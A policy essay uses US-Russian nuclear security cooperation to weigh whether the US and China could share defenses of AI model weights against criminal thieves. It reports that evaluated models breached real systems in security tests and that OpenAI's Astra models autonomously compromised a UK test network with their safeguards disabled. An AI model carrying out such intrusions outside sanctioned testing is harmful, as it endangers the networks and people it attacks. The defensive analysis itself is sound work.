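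In 1993 the United States and Russia signed an agreement on securing nuclear material. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Materials* reports that it made very little progress until April 1994, when the US Energy Department funded its laboratories to work directly with Russian ones. Physics Today's *Doomed to Cooperate* recounts that the scientists had begun with basic research, such as the physics of extreme magnetic fields, and turned to guarding nuclear material once they trusted one another. Talmadge, a political scientist, also credits these low-level contacts, finding that the early work succeeded at important and sensitive sites despite little funding or central control.

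The program grew to cover 25 Russian sites by 2010. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2020) puts its cost to the United States at more than $1 billion over two decades. Workers put up fences and cameras and hung metal doors on storage rooms. Badge systems kept out unauthorized staff, and seals showed whether anyone had opened a container. The sites also got instruments to measure their nuclear material and databases to track it. The Energy Department and the Pentagon also helped secure stored warheads. By early 2007 they reported better security at 62 warhead sites and planned to help secure 35 more by the end of 2008, according to GAO.

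The two countries also fitted 383 Russian border crossings and mail centers with radiation detectors, in case a thief got past the first barrier. The United States paid for 124, Russia paid for 123, and they shared the cost of the other 136, according to Khlopkov, Konukhov and colleagues (2012), in *U.S.-Russian Partnership for Advancing a Nuclear Security Agenda*. Russian companies designed and made the detectors, so Russia had little reason to fear an American backdoor in them. American manufacturers also improved their detectors by working with the Russians.

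### How to secure a building without going inside

Early in 1994, Russia would not let Americans into any site that held plutonium or highly enriched uranium, even a civilian one. *Renewing the Partnership* (Bukharin, Bunn and Luongo, 2000) explains that the Americans overcame this partly by giving Russians access first. That year, they showed Russian experts how they guarded plutonium at Hanford, in Washington state. Russia then agreed to joint work on 30 tons of civilian plutonium at Mayak, a plant in the Urals.

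Cooperation was much harder at weapons sites. Russian experts said their law forbade foreigners to visit the plants that assembled warheads. The FSB, Russia's domestic security service, controlled access and was convinced that the Americans' real aim was to spy. American and Russian laboratories therefore found a way to improve security in buildings that no American could enter. Russian experts looked for weaknesses, partly with American software and methods, and designed the repairs. The two teams discussed which equipment each building needed and why, and the United States bought it. The Russians installed the equipment and sent back written assurances, technical reports, photographs and videotapes to prove that they were using it.

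Under this procedure, the Americans had to learn something about each building, but the Russians kept the full list of its weaknesses to themselves. The procedure still took years to negotiate. The FSB stopped talks about the warhead assembly plants in 1995. Work there began only in 1997, with Russian-made detectors at the exits to catch anyone carrying nuclear material out.

Other programs used different compromises. The Russian Navy worked with a small American team whose members rarely changed. It let them occasionally visit sensitive places after its staff had a chance to cover or block off anything secret. The Pentagon used "trusted agents", Russian citizens who worked for American contractors, to check that Russia was moving warheads in the secure railcars it had been given. Russia allowed these agents into the sites.

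In September 1999 the Energy Department abandoned the arrangement at the weapons sites. An internal audit had criticized the department for paying for work in places its staff could not enter. In a few cases at other sites, Russians might also have misled Americans about what was in a building. The department demanded more access and, when Russia refused, stopped new contracts at two weapons design laboratories and all four assembly plants. Bukharin and colleagues call this "a policy blunder of colossal proportions". They report that the FSB took the demand as confirmation that the Americans were spying, and that Russian experts who had taken risks to defend the work lost credibility at home.

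Bukharin and colleagues strongly supported the program. The department's concern was reasonable, because a videotape can show that a camera is running but not how much plutonium is in the room. The ultimatum largely failed. By the summer of 2000, the department had won limited access at the two design laboratories, but work at the assembly plants had not resumed.

Secrecy limited the program throughout. GAO's 2001 report *Nuclear Nonproliferation* found that the department was improving security for 192 metric tons of material but that Russian secrecy concerns were delaying work on several hundred more.

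The two countries also did little realistic testing, in which a team playing thieves tries to get fake material out. Such tests can be embarrassing. At a US nuclear site in the 1980s, mock terrorists escaped with mock plutonium, and the guards were still shooting at each other 45 minutes later. When cooperation ended in 2014, American teams still listed testing among their most common concerns about Russian sites. An AI laboratory would be similarly reluctant to show a rival the results of its red-team tests.

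### How the work ended

In 2013 the agreement that covered most of the work expired. Its narrower replacement left out Russia's Defense Ministry, so all cooperation with the ministry on guarding warheads ended, according to the Stanley Foundation's *Strengthening International Nuclear Security Cooperation*. Russia had also long disliked site visits and being treated as a recipient of aid.

In 2014 Russia seized Crimea, and the United States cut off the joint nuclear energy research that Russia valued. That December, Russia ended almost all cooperation on nuclear security, which mattered to the United States. Bunn's *Steps for Rebuilding U.S.-Russian Nuclear Security Cooperation* calls the American decision unwise and the Russian response predictable. The most urgent upgrades were finished by then, but GAO found that one site still had several kilometers of incomplete fencing, guard towers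 and sensors. Another site lost a $1 million project to move its guards closer to the material they protected.

The United States soon knew much less about Russian nuclear security because its experts could no longer visit the sites. Since the 2015 budget year, Congress has largely barred the Energy Department's nuclear security agency from paying for new work in Russia. Outside experts told GAO that Russian sites had probably kept up their defenses against outsiders but probably lacked adequate protection against their own staff.

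Still, the worst fears of the 1990s did not come true. Hecker (2023) writes in *Epilogue* that Russia lost only a minimal amount of nuclear material and that nobody stole, sold or diverted a nuclear weapon. Hecker, who helped start the laboratory exchanges, naturally gives them much of the credit. Russia's own guards and economic recovery must have helped too, and nobody can know how many thefts would have happened without the American program. But the program clearly closed some of the gaps that thieves like Smirnov had used.

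The United States did similar work with China on a smaller scale. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes how experts from Stanford and China worked together on security against nuclear and radiological terrorism between 2014 and 2020. The two governments opened a nuclear security training center outside Beijing in 2016. According to NTI (2026), a US nonprofit that works on nuclear threats, strategic competition has since derailed official contact on nuclear security. Experts from the two countries still met unofficially at the center in July.

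### Where the comparison with model weights breaks down

Many of the defenses at a Russian plutonium store have a rough equivalent at an AI laboratory:

| Nuclear defense | What it catches | Closest equivalent for weights |
|---|---|---|
| Fences and guards | An outsider trying to get in | Isolated networks and locked server rooms |
| Radiation detectors at exits | A worker carrying material out | Limits and alarms on outgoing data |
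| Seals on containers | Someone who has opened one | Tamper-proof logs of who read the file |
| Measuring the stock | Missing material | None, because the original file is still there |

The last row matters a great deal because copying model weights leaves the original untouched. If a thief takes 8 kilograms of plutonium, a careful inventory can reveal the loss, and police can end the danger by recovering the plutonium. A thief who copies model weights can make as many further copies as he likes, so an AI laboratory has to catch him before or during the theft.

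Computer defenses also vary less from site to site than physical ones. An American who learned that a camera at Mayak had a blind spot could not use this to steal from any other site. But AI laboratories in Beijing and California may run the same operating system and access-control software, and a weakness in either program could let a thief into both laboratories. This makes it riskier to discuss weaknesses with a rival, but it also makes a shared repair more valuable.

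The greatest difference is in who wants to steal. GAO cites a 2013 estimate that Russia had at least 617,000 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and 120,000 kilograms of plutonium. It also reports that 25 kilograms of the uranium or 8 kilograms of the plutonium could be enough for a bomb. Russia therefore had enough for roughly

617,000 ÷ 25 + 120,000 ÷ 8 = 24,680 + 15,000 = 39,680 bombs.

The United States already had a huge stock of plutonium, so it would have gained almost nothing by stealing enough from Russia for one more bomb, while a terrorist group would have gained its first. Both governments wanted the material to stay where it was, and each could believe that the other did too. Model weights are different because the rival state is one of the most capable thieves and has a great deal to gain by stealing them.

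The FSB worried that the Americans would learn secrets, such as how Russia designed and built its weapons, not that they would steal plutonium. The two sides could often work on securing the material without revealing these secrets, for example by covering a naval fuel assembly before visitors came to look at the locks. Encryption can protect model weights in a similar way, because an engineer can examine the computer that stores an encrypted file without being able to read the file. But it cannot hide the defenses themselves, which would most interest a state that wants to steal the weights.

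Russia and the United States helped each other guard plutonium for 20 years, but they were wary of working together on computer security. Bunn notes that their cooperation never fully addressed it. He also doubts that early talks on the subject could be productive, because each country suspects the other of targeting its nuclear facilities with cyber weapons.

Disputes over access would be easier to avoid with AI. Much of the quarrel between the United States and Russia arose because the United States was paying and had to show Congress that Russia used the money properly. Leading Chinese developers can buy their own equipment. If each country paid for its own defenses, an American engineer could explain a general method without asking to see how a Chinese laboratory had applied it. Experts brought together by the Stanley Foundation in 2014 concluded that countries can share good security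 practices without revealing sensitive information.

### What RAND concluded for AI

RAND's January 2025 commentary advises American experts to begin talking with Chinese colleagues about AI safety before the two countries urgently need to cooperate. It argues that contact between experts helped the United States share PALs with the Soviet Union, and that a lack of contact hindered sharing with China and Pakistan. But it says experts would be safer avoiding technical subjects and discussing how to manage risks, which AI capabilities should count as too dangerous, and how to report incidents.

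RAND's main concern is that safety research can make AI more capable. A test that measures how well a model can hack could also help train it to hack. Research on how models work internally has inspired more efficient designs in a few cases, and such designs would be especially useful to Chinese developers who are short of chips. More reliable AI might also lead China to use it in riskier military roles, a worry much like the one about locks for Pakistan.

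According to the commentary, skilled Chinese researchers will probably discover most of the same techniques, but even a few months' lead could matter. It also suggests that the United States could learn from China about incident reporting, since all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of it. The two governments have since chosen incidents as a subject for their new channel.

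RAND's reading of the PAL history is a little too simple. Earlier contact mattered for the complex exchange with Russia after 1994, but a public speech in 1962 was enough to pass on the basic idea. The Russian case also makes RAND's advice to avoid technical subjects harder to follow, because American and Russian scientists built their trust by doing physics together. Officials who discuss only reporting rules may never develop the trust that let engineers work on locked buildings.

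RAND's concern about capabilities also applies less to weight security, where the main risk is that a rival learns how to get past the defenses. Security engineers could limit this risk by starting, as the physicists did, with work that doesn't involve anyone's secrets. For example, they could build a tamper-proof access log together and test it on an open-weight model, whose weights are already public.

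## Could defense against non-state thieves be shared on its own?

A criminal gang that stole a dangerous AI model from a laboratory in either China or the United States could use it to attack hospitals in the other country. Each country therefore has a selfish reason to want the other's laboratories to keep criminals out. Bucknall and colleagues list such cross-border dangers, which no country can manage alone, among the usual reasons that rivals cooperate on strategic technology.

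The United States and China have at least discussed sharing defenses against non-state thieves. When Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the countries would set up a protocol on best practices "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). Semafor found that opinion in Washington did not divide neatly by party. Senator Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, was open to the idea but wanted details, while others thought a dialogue could backfire. Neither government appears to have published such a protocol since. American officials announced plans for an incident channel before the September summit, but the summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

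### When would sharing pay?

Suppose an American laboratory is deciding whether to share a defense with a Chinese one. From the American point of view, sharing is worthwhile if

(fall in the chance that criminals steal the Chinese model) × (harm that theft would do to the United States)

is greater than

(rise in the chance that China breaches the American laboratory) × (loss from that breach).

This table compares general advice, such as requiring two people to approve access to weights, with the detailed rules that set off the American laboratory's alarms. Every number in it is invented because nobody knows the real values.

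| | General advice | Detailed alarm rules |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the yearly chance of criminal theft in China | 4 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Harm to the United States from that theft | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| **Expected benefit** | **$200 million** | **$250 million** |
| Rise in the yearly chance of a Chinese breach | 0.1 percentage points | 2 percentage points |
| Loss from that breach | $50 billion | $50 billion |
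| **Expected cost** | **$50 million** | **$1 billion** |

The laboratory should share the advice and keep the alarm rules to itself, even though the rules would do more to stop criminals. With these numbers, a breach does ten times as much harm as a criminal theft abroad, so a disclosure is worth making only if it lowers the risk of criminal theft by at least ten points for every point it adds to the risk of a breach. Someone who thinks a stolen model could help criminals start an epidemic would put the harm from criminal theft far above $5 billion and accept a higher risk of a breach.

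The benefit disappears if the Chinese developer publishes the weights, because criminals can then download the model instead of stealing it. The American laboratory still bears the $50 million risk. A delay before publication helps only a little. If criminals would do the $5 billion of damage evenly over two years, and the developer publishes after two months, preventing a theft avoids only two months of damage, or about $417 million. The expected benefit is four percent of that, or about $17 million, which is less than the $50 million risk.

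For now, Americans would gain most by helping to protect Chinese models that stay closed, such as Alibaba's Qwen4-Max. China has a stronger reason to want American laboratories to be secure, because the best American models are closed and more capable than China's.

The inequality leaves out anything the American laboratory learns in return. It also counts better Chinese security purely as a gain, though American intelligence agencies might disagree.

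### Do states and criminals use the same entry points?

The main objection to sharing only defenses against criminals is that no defense works only against criminals. A spy who finds a working password will use it, just as a thief would. RAND listed 38 attack vectors and judged that only about eight were open to states but not to criminals. Some government hackers also steal for themselves in their off hours.

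Recent attacks support the premise. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. None of these attacks exploited new weaknesses, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026).

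A laboratory can tell a rival how to stop criminals without helping foreign spies. If engineers in California advise engineers in Beijing to delete old copies of their weights, Chinese intelligence learns nothing about where the Californian copies are. The advice becomes dangerous when it reveals an entry point that is still open in California, such as a flaw in a login server that the engineers have not yet replaced. Laboratories should therefore sort disclosures by what they reveal about the sharer, because sorting them by the type of attacker will often fail.

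When state and non-state thieves use the same entry points, the advice is also more valuable to the recipient, because one repair keeps out both. The repair also keeps out the sharer's own spies, so the objection is stronger as a reason for an intelligence agency to oppose sharing than as a warning about the laboratory's safety.

### The hardest British test network

On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, published results suggesting that a criminal may soon be able to buy hacking skill that used to require a team. That would also weaken the distinction between criminals and states.

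The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised the Zero Energy test network in every completed run, without human help. The network imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months building it with the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Earlier test networks contained a weak route for the models to find, but the designers of Zero Energy planted none.

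Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the time and cost of a typical success:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the AI Security Institute had not seen models do in its networks before. The best model in April, Claude Mythos Preview, completed a small, weakly defended network in three of ten attempts, according to an earlier post by the institute.

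The test favored the attackers in several ways. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the public could not simply repeat it. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that Zero Energy had automated defenses but no security staff watching for intruders. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute intended, about as much as an attacker would have after first breaking in, though without any passwords. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so there were fewer ways in but also less to search.

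The institute calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because a model that passes every time might have passed a harder test. The results also support OpenAI's decision to put both models in its "Critical" category for hacking. OpenAI puts a model in that category if, for example, it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

### Does cheap AI erase the line between criminals and states?

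RAND classifies attackers partly by their money and staff. An individual professional hacker, the second of its five classes, can spend up to $10,000 on an operation. At $168 a run, that would buy 59 attempts on a network like Zero Energy. A crime syndicate with $1 million could pay for nearly 6,000. If a syndicate and an intelligence agency differed only in skill, much of the gap between them would be gone.

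States probably keep some of their advantage over non-state thieves even in hacking. The security company Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports tests on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra had a success rate of 39 percent on "Hard" challenges, compared with 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". GPT-6.2 Astra may do better. A state also has advantages that no hacking model provides. It can intercept a target's communications, place an agent among the staff or order a supplier to tamper with a delivery, and its hackers don't have to fear arrest at home.

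Criminals also need a model they can use for hacking. OpenAI's safeguards may stop them from using Astra, and they cannot remove safeguards from a model that runs on OpenAI's computers. The NCSC found that attackers were using cheap open models or buying access to commercial ones from illegal resellers. In 2025, open-weight models were six to ten months behind the best closed models at hacking. The AI Security Institute later found that the gap had narrowed, but warned that this trend did not predict whether open models would match the more recent jumps in ability. If the gap is still less than a year, criminals could have a model like Astra during 2027.

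Non-state thieves could get this capability much sooner by stealing the weights. A gang with a stolen copy of Astra could remove its safeguards and use it to break into other laboratories, so a theft in either country would make laboratories in both less safe. This is the best argument that cheap AI attackers strengthen the two countries' shared interest in defense.

AI attackers also strengthen the case for sharing if ordinary defenses still work well enough against them. In the invented example, general advice lowered the chance of criminal theft from 10 percent to 6 percent, preventing two-fifths of thefts. Suppose AI attackers raise the original chance to 40 percent. If the same advice still prevents two-fifths of thefts, it lowers the chance by 16 points, and the benefit rises from $200 million to $800 million. If it prevents only a tenth, it lowers the chance by four points, as before,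 and the benefit stays at $200 million.

Zero Energy gives some reason for concern here, because its designers had followed many standard defensive practices. Most obviously, the network lacked people looking for intruders, and a laboratory's detection methods are among the hardest to share with a rival. However, some defenses do not depend on noticing or outwitting the attacker. An AI model that gets into a network in 15 hours still needs more than 11 days to move a terabyte through a connection physically limited to one megabyte a second. It also cannot approve its own request if a second approval requires a colleague to press a button on a separate device. Laboratories can describe these defenses publicly, so any package of shared defenses against criminals should begin with them.

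### Four packages that rivals could share

The packages below differ in what they would require each country to reveal.

| Package | What both sides would share | What each would keep secret | Possible host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public baseline | Practices that should stop criminal groups | Settings, exceptions and test results | National standards bodies |
| Weight-security standards | Cryptographic protocols, hardware interfaces and methods of checking | Weights, keys and the design of each laboratory's system | International Organization for Standardization (ISO) |
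| Insider-vetting principles | When to check staff and how to limit one person's power | Warning signs and personal files | An industry association |
| Alerts about stolen models | The sale listing, a sample of the file and payment details | How the finder discovered the sale | National incident response teams |

Any agreement to share these defenses would need officials who understand the subject and have the authority to make a deal. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes a shortage of such people in both the United States and China, because the experts who know how to test advanced models often lack political power. In the United States, at least nine agencies and offices have some part in the work, and none clearly leads it. According to Quartz (2026), China wanted the AI talks to be technical rather than political, a format that would suit engineers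 writing a standard better than ministers negotiating a treaty.

### A public baseline against criminals

A baseline would list what every developer of a dangerous model should do to reach roughly RAND's SL3, the level meant to stop crime syndicates. NIST and its Chinese counterpart could publish matching versions without sharing anything privately, so American companies would not need export licenses.

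A rule as simple as keeping fewer copies of the weights could substantially reduce the risk of theft. If a laboratory keeps ten copies, and thieves have an independent 1 percent chance of stealing each one in a year, they have about a 9.6 percent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰) of getting at least one. With three copies, the chance is about 3 percent. Sharing the rule would not reveal where the remaining copies are.

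A baseline comes closest to satisfying the inequality automatically, because it adds almost nothing to the risk of a breach. But its benefit may also be small. RAND has already published most of the advice, and a Chinese developer that ignored RAND might ignore NIST too. The baseline would help only if it changed behavior, for instance because customers or regulators began to require it. Even then, companies could claim to follow it without doing so, or do only what it requires. If the list took two years to agree, companies that did the minimum might be prepared only for the methods criminals used in 2026.

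### Shared standards for protecting weights

Bucknall and colleagues propose a more ambitious project, in which countries would jointly develop technical standards for securing weights. They suggest work on cryptographic protocols, hardware interfaces, and ways for outsiders to check a laboratory's security without access to the weights.

The cryptographic work could include zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. A company could prove that an answer came from a particular model while keeping the model's weights hidden. This would help a customer who suspects the company of substituting a cheaper model. The proof would not rule out theft of the weights, because copying them does not affect it.

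The hardware work concerns security modules, tamper-resistant devices that store keys and use them internally without releasing them. A common interface would specify which commands a module accepts and which it must reject. Each country could then build its own modules, which would reduce the fear of a foreign backdoor. Bucknall and colleagues point to earlier work at ISO, where countries agreed on cryptographic standards and kept control of their own implementations.

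An international committee's approval does not guarantee that a standard is free of backdoors. ISO also adopted Dual_EC_DRBG, the NSA's backdoored random number generator. A mistake in a common interface could expose laboratories in both countries at once, and each government would be tempted to favor its own manufacturers. Bucknall and colleagues describe states and companies using standards to advance their own interests, although they consider Chinese misuse of the process uncommon.

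Outside checks would be the most valuable part and the hardest to arrange. The paper models them on nuclear inspections, which can detect missing plutonium by taking inventory, but an inventory wouldn't show that weights had been copied. Inspectors would have to examine the laboratory's defenses instead, and would learn which ones it uses. Inspectors would not have to visit if chips could remotely confirm which software was running, but Chinese officials would have to trust a signing key that an American manufacturer had put in the chip. The countries could ask an auditor from somewhere like Singapore to inspect both sides and report only "pass" or "fail", but both intelligence services would then have a strong reason to hack the auditor.

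The cryptography and the interfaces satisfy the inequality if engineers develop them in public. Checks on working laboratories probably don't satisfy it today, except checks of narrow claims that inspectors can confirm without touring the laboratory, such as how much data a cable can carry.

### Principles for vetting insiders

Every laboratory has employees who could steal something valuable. The two countries could agree that developers should check staff before giving them access to weights, repeat the checks when their jobs change, end access as soon as they resign, and never let one person act alone. The International Atomic Energy Agency, to which both countries belong, set a precedent with its guidance on insiders at nuclear sites. An industry association would be a more natural forum for AI companies, but the leading American one has no Chinese members.

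A check at hiring would have done little to stop Linwei Ding, who joined Google about three years before he began copying its files. Continuous monitoring can flag far more innocent people than thieves. Suppose one of a laboratory's 1,000 employees is a thief, and a monitoring program catches 90 percent of thieves but wrongly flags 5 percent of honest staff. It will flag about 50 innocent people, and any given flagged employee will have less than a 2 percent chance of being the thief. The principles should therefore rely more on limiting what one person can do than on judging who is loyal.

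The two governments might still disagree about whose loyalty to question. Each would want its laboratories to look hardest at employees with ties to the other country, and a text both could sign would have to leave this out. In the United States, a vetting rule could easily lead laboratories to suspect anyone with Chinese ancestry. In China, employees might reasonably fear that the state would use their security files for other purposes. Agreed limits on what employers may ask would help staff in both countries, but governments are unlikely to accept them for workers they consider important to national security.

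Such principles would reveal very little, because spies already assume that employers check their staff. The principles would also be hard to enforce, and an employer could adopt all of them but carry them out poorly.

### Alerts about stolen models offered for sale

Suppose a researcher at an American security company sees someone on a criminal forum offering the unreleased weights of a DeepSeek model for $2 million. The researcher could alert China's national incident response team, which would tell DeepSeek. The alert would contain the listing, the seller's payment address and a sample of the file. The researcher would not need to explain how they got into the forum.

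DeepSeek could check the claim by comparing a few thousand numbers in the sample with its own weights. An exact digital fingerprint would fail to match if the thief had changed even one number, but even compressed weights should correlate with the originals far more closely than chance would allow. The check would also expose hoaxes, which would probably be common because anyone can easily attach a famous name to a large random file.

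An alert about a stolen model could prompt a rival government to buy the weights from the thief. Chinese intelligence could do this if Beijing were alerted to the theft of an American model, and American agencies would face the same temptation with DeepSeek's. Alerts should therefore go only to the model's owner, who could decide whether to ask anyone else for help. Governments might still delay their own alerts until their agencies had bought the weights, so private security companies may be more reliable senders.

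Speed matters more than secrecy because buyers can resell the model. If each new buyer sold it to two others a week later, one copy would become 31 after four weeks. An alert in the first hours might let police arrest the seller, while an alert a month later would mainly help the owner prepare for the consequences. The two governments could use the incident channel for urgent cases, but neither has said that it covers theft.

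No theft of a leading developer's weights has come to light, so nobody has tested how such a market would work. Telling a rival about its stolen property reveals very little, and the arrangement would require almost nothing until somebody needed it. The arrangement therefore satisfies the inequality more easily than the standards do.

### Would better security encourage a race?

Better weight security could also worsen the rivalry by giving both countries more reason to rush to build the most powerful AI. If the loser of that race can steal the winner's model soon after it is finished, winning brings only a short lead and losing is not a disaster. Secure weights make the lead last longer.

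Suppose, for illustration, that each month of lead is worth 10 points to a state. By skipping safety tests, its laboratory can raise its chance of finishing first from 50 to 60 percent, but the extra risk of an accident is equivalent to losing 5 points. If the rival will steal the model after two months, the lead is worth 20 points and the better chance of winning it is worth only 2, so the laboratory should run the tests. If good security preserves the lead for 12 months, the lead is worth 120 points and the better chance is worth 12, so the laboratory should skip them.

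The opposite effect is just as plausible. A laboratory that expects thieves to copy its model within two months is under pressure to skip three months of safety tests, because it would lose its lead before they finished. A laboratory with a secure 12-month lead could run the same tests and still be nine months ahead. Secure weights would also make agreements more useful, since a promise by both countries to hold back a dangerous model would do little good if a gang could copy the model and post it online.

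Which effect is larger depends on what the leading state does with its lead, and there is little evidence about that. Bessent said in May that it was "of utmost importance" for the United States to stay ahead and that he did not want to stifle innovation (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). This suggests that the government does not plan to give up much of its lead for the sake of caution, though a remark in a television interview is weak evidence of policy.

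The worry about racing applies mostly to security that stops states. If a laboratory keeps out criminals but not Chinese intelligence, its lead over China lasts about as long as before. Defense against criminals lengthens the lead slightly, because a criminal might otherwise steal a model and post it publicly, where China could get it too. Someone who fears a race therefore has much less reason to oppose this defense than to oppose SL5.

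### Would a state prefer its rival's weights to stay stealable?

American spies might prefer Chinese laboratories to be a little careless about security. They could study a stolen model to learn how far China had got and whether it was building AI weapons, and they could search it for weaknesses. Chinese intelligence has at least as much to gain from careless American laboratories. An official who thinks this way would add another loss to the inequality, equal to the fall in the chance that the sharer's own spies succeed multiplied by the value of their success.

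That cost can make sharing a net loss. In the earlier invented example, general advice had a benefit of $200 million and a cost of $50 million. Suppose a copy of the Chinese model would be worth $20 billion to the United States. If the advice lowers the American agencies' yearly chance of getting a copy by half a percentage point, it costs another $100 million, and the total of $150 million is still less than the benefit. If it lowers the chance by a full point, the total cost is $250 million, which is more than the benefit.

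The argument is weakest where a rival publishes its best models, because spies do not need to steal them. It also depends on intelligence agencies keeping stolen models safe, but each theft would create another copy for criminals to steal. The NSA has already lost powerful hacking tools that criminals later used against hospitals. Gangs can also use an entry point that American spies keep open in a Chinese laboratory, and cheap AI attackers may help them find it sooner.

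A government that accepted the argument would probably not say so. It could publicly endorse cooperation against criminals and then let the technical talks stall, and its partner would have trouble telling this from ordinary bureaucratic delay. A security baseline that stops only criminals would hinder intelligence agencies least, because they could still recruit an employee or tamper with equipment deliveries.
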